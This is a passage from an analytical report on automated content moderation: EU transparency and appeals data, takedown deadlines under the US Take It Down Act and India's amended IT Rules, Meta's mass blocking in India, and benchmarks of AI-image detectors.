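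The formula gives an impossible 145% for Snapchat, so the company's three figures cannot describe one set of decisions. It may have combined results from different countries or tests. The table therefore cannot be used to rank platforms, and a platform with a lower score may simply have chosen a harder test.

Even if the eight platforms had been right in 99% of their 794 million own-initiative actions, they would have made almost eight million mistakes in six months. According to TikTok's own figures, reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, the company removed about 112 million items in that half-year, 93.8% of them by software without prior human review, and later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as correct. The remaining 2.4% comes to about 2.5 million wrong decisions, or nearly 14,000 a day.

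For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) had reported an accuracy of 99.2% on 27.8 million removals, which would mean only about 222,000 mistakes. TikTok then began to count comments, and the new template may have changed how it calculated the rates, so the software itself probably did not get ten times worse over the summer.

Platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language, which could show whether software works less well for some speakers than for others. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered only seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Even complete figures could not be used to test FRA's concern about Arabic speakers, because Arabic is not an official EU language.

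### When the reports and the database disagree

A platform's report and its entries in the database should describe the same activity. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with 630 million statements of reasons from the database and found large differences. The table shows the platforms with the largest differences for actions they took on their own initiative under their own terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its report |
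|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

For actions after legal notices, Snapchat's mismatch is in the opposite direction, with 1,755,538 in the database and 2,961 in its report. For own-initiative actions, the database and report counts were much closer for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest.

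The records of automation also conflict. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, although it made almost every decision on the day of the post. It also labelled almost all its entries as synthetic media, presumably including many ordinary posts. TikTok's 91% may therefore stand out partly because TikTok reports automation more candidly than its competitors.

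Filing delays make the database even harder to use for studying speed. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay between making a decision and filing it was about 31 days. TikTok's median delay was nearly 18 days. Someone who mistook the filing date for the removal date would conclude that both platforms were very slow to remove content.

The database may also be too coarse to reveal a change in behaviour. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the 2024 European elections, when platforms had promised extra safeguards, and found no meaningful change in the volume or timing of moderation. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms did little differently or the database failed to show what they did. A study that used the database to look for the effect of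 a new deadline would face the same uncertainty.

### What the 50 million reversals count

In February 2026 the Commission announced that platforms had reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, or 30% of the 165 million that users had appealed through platforms' internal systems. The 30% covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions. The eight social media platforms alone reported nearly five times as many own-initiative actions in a single half-year as the 165 million appealed decisions.

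The total also covers suspended accounts and posts with reduced visibility as well as deletions. People can complain when a platform rejects their notices, so a successful complaint can lead the platform to remove content. The Commission's announcement does not break the reversals down by type.

The appeals data also include online shops. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard analysed the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome that very large platforms decided in the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of these cases, or 17.7 million. Google Shopping reversed 90.3% of its 2.3 million, and the clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of about half a million. Restoring a mistakenly blocked shoe listing corrects a real error, but it is not evidence about the deletion of political speech.

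Among social media platforms, TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints and YouTube in 9.6% of 7 million. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, over 90% of all such suspensions by very large platforms. Either it attracts an unusual number of frivolous appeals or it takes a strict view of what counts as frivolous, which would discourage some people with good cases. Its lower reversal rate therefore does not necessarily mean that its original decisions were more often right.

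TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, nearly three times the 2.5 million mistakes implied by its precision figure. Both numbers can be right, because users can also contest suspensions and restrictions, which the removal figures exclude. The reversals equal 2.8% of the 259 million actions TikTok reported taking on its own initiative. That is a better rough guide to confirmed mistakes than 46.2%, but it leaves out mistakes that users never complained about and may include reversed decisions to leave content up.

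A platform can lower its reversal rate by rejecting more complaints. HateAid succeeded with 24% of its complaints about rejected notices in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025, when Facebook and Instagram were answering them faster. Experts commissioned by Facebook advised in 2019 that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy", according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. They wanted companies to publish precision and recall for human decisions too. The harmonised reports give those measures only for software, so they can't be used to compare people with machines, and the argument about deadlines depends on that comparison.

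### What outside reviewers decided

Out-of-court bodies make judgements that platforms do not control. Ireland-based Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) separates them by type, and the table combines the report's rounded totals.

| Complaint | Decisions after seeing the content | Against the platform | Decisions by default |
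|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Platform left the content up | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Platform suspended the account | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

In 72% of all decisions, the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. These defaults are evidence of poor cooperation, but not that the platform had misjudged anything. YouTube, which sent no content during an earlier reporting period, argued that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

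If defaults counted as errors, platforms would have been wrong in 88% of the centre's cases. Where the centre saw the content, it found the platform wrong in 59% of cases, usually for removing too little. It identified only about 300 wrongful removals. It judged posts against the platforms' own rules, without considering whether they were lawful.

Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, and suggested that the cases that reach this stage might be stronger or that platforms might judge their own decisions too generously. Wins by default probably account for much of this figure too, since Appeals Centre Europe handled many of the disputes.

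A second body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Where a platform had restricted content and was supposed to provide that content for review, User Rights decided 66% of cases because information was missing, nearly always in the user's favor. Two of the paper's five authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its service is needed, though they report these limits.

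Few people take a dispute this far, so neither 52% nor 72.1% is an error rate for moderation as a whole. Very large platforms received about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Suppose 50 of a platform's 1,000 removals are wrong, and users take 20 of those and 20 correct removals to an outside body. The body would overturn half of the removals it reviewed, although only 5% of all the removals were wrong.

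The choice of cases can matter even more when organisations bring them. Three groups that monitor hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content left up, and it sided with them 68% of the time. User Rights agreed with HateAid in every case it closed, which is unsurprising because lawyers had screened the posts beforehand. These groups looked for illegal or abusive posts that platforms had missed. No organisation appears to have searched as systematically for lawful posts that platforms had deleted, partly because deleted posts are much harder to find.

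Platforms do not always restore a post when the user wins a dispute. User Rights measured how often platforms ended up handling content as it had recommended, and the rate ranged from nearly 90% at TikTok to about 13% at Meta's platforms. Restoring a post can also take months. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the photograph in March 2026.

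## From 2025: 48 hours in the United States and three hours in India

The United States and India added deadlines while the EU was replacing Germany's 24-hour rule with duties that have no fixed deadline. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to act on a request to remove an intimate image. India's amended IT Rules, in effect since 20 February 2026, allow three hours for official orders and two for some private complaints. Realistic AI-generated images were a main reason for both laws, which also require platforms to look for copies of what they remove.

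### What an American removal request contains

Suppose a woman finds a nude photograph of herself on a public forum. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires her written removal request to include a signature from her or someone she has authorised, enough information to find the picture, contact details, and a brief statement of her good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The statement must include any relevant information that would help the forum determine that she did not consent to publication. The Act doesn't require her to swear that the statement is true or to prove who she is.

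The forum must then remove the photograph as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Act does not require the forum to notify the person who posted the photograph, and that person has no right to a counter-notice like the one in American copyright law. The takedown section sets no penalty for a false request.

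The Act protects a forum that removes a photograph in good faith only if the facts made it apparent that publishing the photograph was unlawful. A forum that deleted a holiday snapshot without looking at it might not be protected, but the Act does not penalize that mistake.

The takedown duty covers more than the crime the Act created. Publishing a real intimate image of an adult is a crime only if the image is not a matter of public concern, the person did not voluntarily expose what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and the publisher intended or caused harm. The takedown section contains none of these limits. A user's post of a leaked nude photograph of a senator as evidence in a blackmail scandal may be legal, but the senator can still send a takedown request that meets every formal requirement.

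Unlike Germany's NetzDG, the Act has no minimum size for a platform. It covers public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, including those run by non-profits, but not email or broadband providers. A hobby forum with one volunteer moderator has the same 48 hours as Facebook, even over a weekend.

### Matching a file and judging consent

To decide the woman's request properly, the forum has to know whether the picture is intimate, whether it shows her, whether she agreed to its publication, and where the copies are. A classifier can usually recognise nudity, and hash matching can find exact copies. Neither these tools nor a human reviewer who sees only the picture can tell whether she consented, because a model may publish a photograph of herself and a former partner may repost the same file against her will.

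More time would help only if the forum used it to ask questions, such as by writing to the person who posted the photograph. That person may not read the message within 48 hours, and the forum has to act before it gets an answer. A deadline can therefore cause over-removal even when no moderation software is involved. How often this happens depends on how many platforms would ask if they had a month. Most services in the 2016 copyright study removed doubtful material even though they had no fixed deadline, which suggests that many would not ask.

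The penalty gives platforms another reason not to ask. Suppose that a wrongful removal costs a platform $100 in lost business (W), and that wrongly rejecting a valid request always costs it $53,088 (L). Under the earlier cost formula, removal is then cheaper whenever the request has more than about a 0.2% chance of being valid. If only one in a hundred wrongly rejected requests led to a penalty, the threshold would rise to about 16%. Most requests about intimate images are probably likelier than that to be valid, so a platform that minimised its own costs would still grant nearly all of them.

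Once the forum has accepted a request, matching software removes the file wherever else it appears. This spares a woman who made an honest request from having to find and report every copy herself, but if the request was false, the software removes every lawful copy too. The matching may be flawless in both cases, so testing the software would not show how many lawful images it removes, which depends on how many requests are false.

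### Victims' need for speed and the risk of false requests

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, recounts that in October 2023 two American high-school students found that classmates had used AI to make fake explicit images of them from public photos on their social media profiles. The two students' families later asked Congress for a federal law.

Victims have good reasons to want a deadline. A girl cannot get a picture back once her classmates have saved it, so a response that takes three weeks is of little use to her. With a fixed deadline, she also knows when a platform is late and can complain to the regulator. Copyright law was a poor substitute because the photographer usually owns the copyright, so a victim could generally use a copyright notice only if she had taken the picture herself.

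By this reasoning, 48 hours is not especially fast. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, much of the exposure happened even when the average delay was one day. India's two-hour limit fits the victims' argument better. For a picture that students keep reposting, the duty to find copies may matter more than the exact deadline.

Miers accepts that such images do serious harm, mainly to women, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's wording leaves room for abuse. A former partner could pose as an adult performer's representative and have her lawful pictures taken down, costing her income. A politician could report an unflattering picture that isn't intimate and hope the platform removes it without checking. People have misused copyright notices in similar ways, against business rivals and to suppress criticism.

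Nobody has published data on how often people send false requests under the Act. Even if a fair number are false, believing them may be the right policy for intimate images. A platform that wrongly refuses to remove a woman's nude picture can harm her badly, and removing a picture by mistake usually does the public little harm. Tolerating as many mistaken removals of political speech would be much harder to defend.

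That argument doesn't apply if the sender is not the person in the picture or the picture is not intimate. A reviewer can often tell within seconds that the reported material isn't intimate, such as a newspaper article or a portrait of a clothed politician. Unless requests arrive in huge numbers, 48 hours is ample time for this check. A platform that let software approve every request would probably do so to save money rather than to meet the deadline.

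### What the regulator has asked of platforms

Enforcement against platforms began on 19 May 2026. The week before, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit and the dating company Match Group, to remind them of the date, according to the FTC (2026). The agency also opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to submit them.

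In a post for businesses, the FTC (2026) tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and to make requests easy to track, for instance by giving each one a report number and sending status updates. Automating this paperwork would be sensible, and a platform could still have a person decide whether to remove the image.

The duty to remove copies creates more pressure to automate. The Act requires reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, but the FTC's same post says more bluntly that platforms must "remove duplicates within 48 hours". *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives clients a similar summary. A cautious company that read only these summaries would want hash matching across its whole service, because no staff could compare millions of pictures by eye. The FTC's letter to companies adds to that pressure by suggesting hashing.

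A longer deadline would do little to relieve this pressure. Even if Congress had allowed 30 days, a large platform would still have needed software to find the copies. The 48-hour limit probably matters more at small services, which may have nobody on duty at weekends. Accepting every request automatically could be their cheapest way to comply.

The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexual image. The companies appeared to give victims no way to ask for removal. The letters are therefore about missing procedures rather than late decisions, and they provide no evidence about mistaken removals.

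In September 2026 the FTC published another guide for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites them to report a platform that has not removed the image or responded after 48 hours. There seems to be no similar channel for people whose lawful pictures a platform has deleted, so if the agency ever publishes its complaint figures, they will mostly show under-removal.

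As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public counts of requests, removals or refusals under the Act, and no lawsuits or fines for breaking its takedown duties are publicly known. The Act has given platforms reasons to automate, but it is unknown whether they have done so because of it or whether they now delete more lawful images.

### Who can start the clock in India

India has several new limits, and they are much shorter. The table follows the official text published by India's electronics ministry, MeitY (2026), and the ministry's answers to common questions in *IT Act & Rules*.

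| What the platform receives | Who can start the clock | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or official notice to remove unlawful content | A court, or an officer authorised in writing; for the police, at least a Deputy Inspector General | 36 hours | Three hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual images or impersonation, including morphed pictures | The person affected, or someone acting for them | 24 hours | Two hours |
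| Complaint asking for removal of other content that the rules prohibit | A user or victim | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | A user or victim | 15 days | Seven days |

In the ministry's example of the three-hour rule, a platform that receives a notice about a deceptive AI-generated video at 11:00 a.m. must disable the video by 2:00 p.m. As with the EU's one-hour orders, the platform mainly needs people on duty to find and block the video. A company that doubts the official's judgement has little time to object, and if it refuses, it risks losing its safe harbour.

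The two-hour rule leaves more to the platform. When somebody complains about a morphed picture of themselves, no court or official has ruled on it, so the company has to decide whether it is an impersonation, a sexual image or a joke. A fake nude of a private person is an easy case, but a cartoonish picture of a minister in a judge's robe is harder, and two hours may not be enough to find a reviewer who knows the language and the political quarrel behind it. There appear to be no published data on how platforms have handled complaints under the shorter limit.

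The amendments also make removal legally safer. A platform doesn't lose its safe harbour by removing content in compliance with the rules, even if it learned of the violation through automated tools. MeitY says this lets companies act proactively against unlawful synthetic media without fear of losing safe harbour. The change lowers W in the cost formula, while the threat of losing safe harbour keeps L high.

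### Software checks before a post appears

Some of India's automation duties apply without a complaint or an order. Before a large social media platform publishes a user's post, it must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, use "appropriate technical measures" to check the answer, and label the post if either the user or the check confirms that it is. The ministry suggests asking a yes-or-no question, then checking the file's metadata and other signs of AI generation.

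The rules define synthetic media as audio or pictures that software has created or altered so that they look real and seem to show a real person or event. They exempt routine editing, such as colour correction, and good-faith work on documents and teaching materials. They contain no general exemption for satire or news.

Platforms that let people create or share synthetic media also have to deploy technical measures to stop unlawful content. This includes child abuse material and intimate images published without consent, but also "vulgar" or "indecent" content and depictions that misrepresent a real person in a way likely to deceive. Software might reliably recognise a known abuse image, but it would have to predict how viewers will understand a fake speech by a politician to decide whether it is likely to deceive them.

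Platforms must check a user's answer before publishing the post, so a platform with millions of daily uploads cannot use human reviewers without delaying nearly every post. The time limit is in effect zero, and in this respect the timing required by Indian law does push platforms towards automation. Mistakes usually have milder consequences than under a takedown rule, though. If the software wrongly classifies a genuine photograph as synthetic, the photograph gets a misleading label but stays online.

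*India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists expanded duties to detect content proactively among the main changes. An older rule required large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools against depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and against exact copies of content they had already removed after an order. The new text drops "endeavour", so the tools are now compulsory.

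### From 41,357 restrictions to 5.44 million

Meta blocked 41,357 items in India under local law in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026, according to Sinha. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that the number was about 28,000 in the first half of 2025, so it was already rising, but far more slowly.

Official orders alone cannot explain the jump. According to government figures quoted by Sinha, agencies sent about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms combined between March and July 2026, 82% of them from state authorities. Even if every one had gone to Meta, the company would have blocked about 18 items for each address. The two periods don't match exactly, but that can't account for such a large gap. The gap fits Meta's explanation that its software was finding copies.

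The 298,000 addresses average about 1,950 a day. If they arrived evenly, three people on duty at all times could open them all, at the 30 an hour each assumed earlier. They probably arrive in bursts, and a careful legal assessment takes longer than two minutes. But a company of Meta's size could meet the three-hour limit on orders without leaving the decisions to software.

A change in automated blocking in one country can raise or lower Meta's worldwide total by tens of millions of restrictions. The number of restrictions under local law fell from more than 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the following half-year because automated blocking declined in Indonesia, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Indonesia still had the most restrictions of any country in the first half of 2026, with 20.6 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s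 India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026). Indonesia and India together accounted for about 96% of that half-year's total.

The three-hour limit and the compulsory search for copies took effect on the same day, so the timing of the increase is not enough to separate their effects. But the three-hour limit applies to items that an order identifies, while the rule on copies sets no number of hours. Most of the increase would probably have happened even if India had made the search compulsory but kept the 36-hour limit.

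Meta could also have had people check the matches. Even if all 5.44 million restrictions came after 20 February, they averaged about 41,500 a day. About 170 people could review that many in eight-hour shifts at 30 items an hour. The rules call for automated tools or other suitable mechanisms to find copies, and they don't forbid a person from looking at a match before the platform blocks it.

### Were the blocked posts really copies?

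Meta says that its system detects "100% identical copies" and that it is still refining an "unprecedented" technical effort. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party disputes this. In a petition to the Delhi High Court on 25 November 2026, it listed harmless posts that Meta had blocked in India since late September. According to Sinha, they included birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes, all containing the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader in the lower house of parliament. Meta blocked some posts on the day they appeared and others months later, and restored some.

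The petition alleges that Meta has been using Gandhi's name and pictures as keywords for blocking (Jha, 2026, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*). Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January.

Image matching could have removed the posts without any keyword filter. For example, the police might order the removal of a post that combines a common photograph of Gandhi with an unlawful caption. If the system stores a fingerprint of the photograph alone, it would treat every birthday greeting with the same photograph as an identical copy. It would also remove old posts once it compared them with the new fingerprint. This is only a possibility, and it wouldn't explain why posts that contained Gandhi's name but no previously blocked picture were blocked. Meta could help settle the question by showing the court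 which item under a removal order each post matched.

If this explanation is correct, Meta would have to change what it compares, for example by matching the whole post instead of the picture alone, because a better matching algorithm would not solve the problem. It would also have to check whether the new post uses the picture in the same way as the one named in the order, since the same photograph can appear in an abusive post and on a wedding invitation.

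Other cases are also disputed. According to Sinha, Instagram's automated systems restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October, and the digital rights group SFLC.in found that Meta was withholding posts about a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, a former Congress president. The legal news site LiveLaw lost two Instagram reels about Supreme Court hearings. On 19 November the Delhi High Court issued notice on the site's petition to restore them, which also challenges the rule on automated blocking (LiveLaw, 2026).

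Judging by these examples and Meta's decision to restore some of the posts, its system has probably blocked lawful content. The examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people who complain publicly tend to have lawyers, large audiences or a political party behind them. Nobody outside the company has examined a random sample of the 5.44 million restricted items. If 1% of those restrictions were wrong, Meta would have made 54,400 mistakes in half a year, but no published evidence indicates whether the true share is higher or lower.

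### When the order itself is the problem

Some contested restrictions in India began with an official notice. In February 2026, Meta blocked two AI-generated videos of Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani, which the Congress party had posted, after Delhi Police sent takedown notices. Meta said that the videos broke none of its own rules but that it could lose its safe harbour if it ignored the notices, according to Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India*.

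Meta did not need a classifier to find the videos, lawful or not, and it would have had the same reason to comply if the deadline had been three hours, 36 hours or a week.

Platforms have also blocked larger accounts. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) reports that in July, after a protest, Instagram made the account of the Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical movement that has since reached 24.8 million followers, temporarily unavailable in India. The movement's founder blamed Modi. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) describes officials forcing platforms to take down posts by journalists, activists and political parties, with little transparency or legal recourse for the people affected.

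In 2015, India's Supreme Court upheld an older power to block online content because the law limited that power to narrow grounds and required safeguards, including written reasons and a chance for affected speakers to be heard. Sinha argues that the government has since built a second system outside those limits. Officials can now use an online portal called Sahyog to send notices about content they consider unlawful under any Indian statute.

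The government has added some safeguards. Amended rules on official notices, in force since November 2025, are meant to make removals transparent, proportionate and accountable, according to Digital India, a government website. Police notices must also come from an officer ranked Deputy Inspector General or higher. Senior officers may be less likely than junior ones to send careless notices, but they still belong to the authority that wants the post removed.

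The rules also don't require anyone to tell users about an order. In October 2026 a High Court held that notifying affected users is essential to natural justice (Hindustan Times, *In spotlight after HC ruling*, 2026). A person who knows which order led to a removal can challenge the official who issued it. Without that information, even the person who wrote the post may not know whether an official, a reviewer or a matching system made the mistake.

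The comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging the Sahyog portal and the rules behind it in the Bombay High Court, which gave the government until 29 July to reply (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). X has also challenged the portal. These cases mostly concern who may order a removal and how, while the two Delhi petitions concern what software does afterwards. If the Delhi petitioners win, platforms might no longer have to search for copies automatically, but the three-hour limit on orders could remain.

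The government may extend its powers. In a consultation that closed on 14 April, it proposed further changes to strengthen platforms' compliance with the ministry's clarifications, advisories and directions, according to MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026). If a platform had to follow general advisories as well as orders about particular posts, it would have to decide which posts each advisory covered. That would take far more judgement, by people or classifiers, than blocking a post that an official has already identified.

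### Britain's 48-hour duty

The British proposal for a 48-hour limit on intimate images became law in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but there is no record yet of how platforms apply it or how many mistakes they make.

As in the United States, matching software can trace copies of these images once somebody has judged the first one, but it cannot make that first judgment because it cannot detect consent. The large possible fines give companies a strong reason to accept doubtful reports. The threat of prosecution adds less pressure, since late removal alone does not lead to prosecution.

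The regulator, Ofcom, could still obtain the kind of figures missing in the United States. It would need platforms to record how many reports they reject, how many removals they later reverse, and whether a person looked at the image before the first decision. If platforms started keeping these records before the duty took effect, Ofcom could also see whether the deadline changed anything.

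## Detecting synthetic media when the law requires it

India's check before publication works only if software can detect whether a realistic picture or recording came from AI. A platform can compare the file with known copies, read marks that an AI tool attached when it made the file, or run a classifier that looks for signs that AI generated it. Only a classifier gives any information about an unmarked file that nobody has examined before.

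### Matching known files

The simplest kind of hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. To find near copies, a platform can shrink each picture to a small grid and record whether each square is brighter than the one beside it, which might produce a string of 64 ones and zeros. Suppose compressing a picture flips three of them, while cropping it flips 25 because the grid now covers different parts of the scene. A platform that accepts up to ten differences finds the compressed copy but misses the cropped one. If it accepts 25, it finds both, but it also matches some unrelated pictures with a similar layout.

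Hash matching can find copies of a known picture, but it cannot find a new fake or show whether AI made the picture. Someone who asks an image generator for the same scene again gets a new file with a different hash. Knowing whether AI made the picture matters less for intimate images, because the American takedown duty covers both real and AI-generated ones, and the platform has to find copies of either.

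### Marks attached at creation

Some AI tools attach a signed record of how they made or changed a file. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signature reveals tampering, but the record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and some services remove it when they process an upload.

A watermark is a faint signal in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when the record attached to the file is lost. Google's watermarking system is SynthID, which OpenAI adopted in 2026, and Meta's is Content Seal. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reports that heavy compression or editing can make SynthID's detector fail. The detector also failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image.

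Cropping an AI-generated image can prevent a detector from identifying it. In a Reuters analysis, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, Vyas and Davis (2026) tested Meta's public detector on 40 images from the company's own generator. It recognised all the originals, but failed on 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal it detects. The test was small, but people often crop pictures without meaning to hide anything.

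A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or altered the file. A missing watermark shows very little, since the file may be a cropped copy, or may come from an older model or a tool that adds no mark. People who want to deceive can choose such a tool.

### Looking for traces of generation

A classifier can work without cooperation from the maker of the generation tool. Developers train it on many real and generated images until it picks up statistical differences, often in fine texture that people do not notice. Nvidia's video detector, for example, scores each frame for such traces and then estimates the probability that the whole video is synthetic.

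Different generators leave different traces in their images, so a classifier trained on last year's synthetic images may miss this year's. Compression causes both missed fakes and false alarms, because it can erase the traces in a fake and make a real photograph look artificial.

General-purpose AI models that accept images can also use what they have learned about the world to detect fakes. When researchers gave several of them a fake picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire, Kimi-K3 flagged it as fake, partly because the real sign had survived the fire. GPT-5.6-sol classified the same picture as real and cited its plausible lighting and terrain.

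### Results on images that people shared

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) describes detectors that scored close to 1 in AUC on academic test sets. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. The paper's own test set consists of video, audio and images that internet users flagged as possible fakes in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on this set and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. The loss left the open-source detectors close to 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing.

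Adjusting how detectors are trained closed part of that gap. Three open-source models that researchers had adapted to the new material reached 61 to 69% accuracy, against 82% for the best commercial detector. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung then reached 81% by adjusting the training settings of one simple method (*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, 2025). *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found that those only a few years old were largely obsolete.

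*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent test. It ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The researchers used news reports, fact-checks and social media posts to find the 600 images, which had circulated online, many in support of false claims. Human reviewers confirmed the evidence that each of these images was AI-generated or AI-edited.

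| Type of detector | Number tested | AI images caught, average | Real photographs wrongly flagged, average | Best overall: caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | B-Free: 36.3% / 3.1% |
| Multimodal models specialised in forensics | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | UniGenDet: 45.0% / 9.6% |
| General-purpose multimodal models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | Gemini-3.8-Flash: 60.0% / 1.6% |

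The best detector missed 40% of the fakes. One specialised model, FakeVLM, caught 66.5% but also flagged nearly half of the real photographs. On 222 of the 600 AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors gave the wrong answer.

All ten image classifiers did worse on this test set than on eight older ones. Yu and colleagues scored each classifier by averaging the share of fakes it caught and the share of real photographs it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. One classifier fell from 95% on the older sets to 61% on this one. The classifiers were also worse at ranking fakes above real photographs, so a more sensitive setting would not have solved the problem.

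These rates do not apply to everything people upload. The researchers looked for images that had deceived somebody or attracted a journalist's attention, and an ordinary AI picture, such as a cat in a spacesuit, is easier to spot. But platforms most need help with the deceptive images. Some of the pictures may have been in the general-purpose models' training data, which would have helped them. But the researchers gave them only the image and allowed little or no step-by-step reasoning, which put them at a disadvantage. A stronger model with time to search for the original might do considerably better.

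Text around a picture can help general-purpose models detect that it is AI-generated. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 126 AI images that had appeared inside a post or collage, using both the full file and a version cropped to the picture. With the cropped versions, image classifiers caught 5 percentage points more on average, but general-purpose models caught 12.8 points fewer. GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate fell from 62% to 34%. It rejected one picture of a train because of a visible watermark from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same picture once the watermark was cropped out. A platform that sends such a model only the cropped picture removes some of the best evidence.

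### Real photographs with small changes

Local edits are even harder to detect. A Chinese newspaper reported that someone had submitted an edited photograph as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. The edit removed two vehicles parked in front of a shop. None of the 24 detectors classified both the original and the edited version correctly. Yu and colleagues could pair 20 edited photographs with their originals, and for 17 of those pairs, most detectors classified both versions as real.

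The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) also found that most detectors missed the newspaper's own AI edits to real pictures. The White House had posted an altered image of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, and most detectors classed it as real.

The opposite mistake is to flag an image when an AI edit changed nothing important. In a study for the company NewsGuard, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) made two AI-edited versions of each of 15 news photographs from the Iran war. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for instance by adding a missile strike. The table shows how many of the 15 images in each set the tools flagged as AI.

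| Tool | Unedited photographs | Light edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(NewsGuard gives both nine images and 73% for Hive's last figure, and 73% would be 11.)

Together, the tools wrongly flagged unedited photographs in 10 of 75 checks, or 13%. The exact rates mean little because the test used only 15 pictures from one war and the free or cheapest version of each tool. The differences between the tools are more useful. Hive and Sightengine left most of the harmless edits unflagged, but Sightengine also missed two-thirds of the serious ones. The other three tools flagged nearly all the edits, both serious and harmless.

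The tools that flagged the light edits had some justification, because AI had changed those pictures. But Indian law exempts routine editing from its labelling duty, and EU law exempts standard editing from its duty to mark AI output. Detecting a trace of AI does not show whether an edit is exempt. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, blur and unusual lighting can cause false alarms, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. The genuine pictures most likely to be wrongly flagged may therefore be ones the public has good reason to see.

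### Do platforms label what they could recognise?

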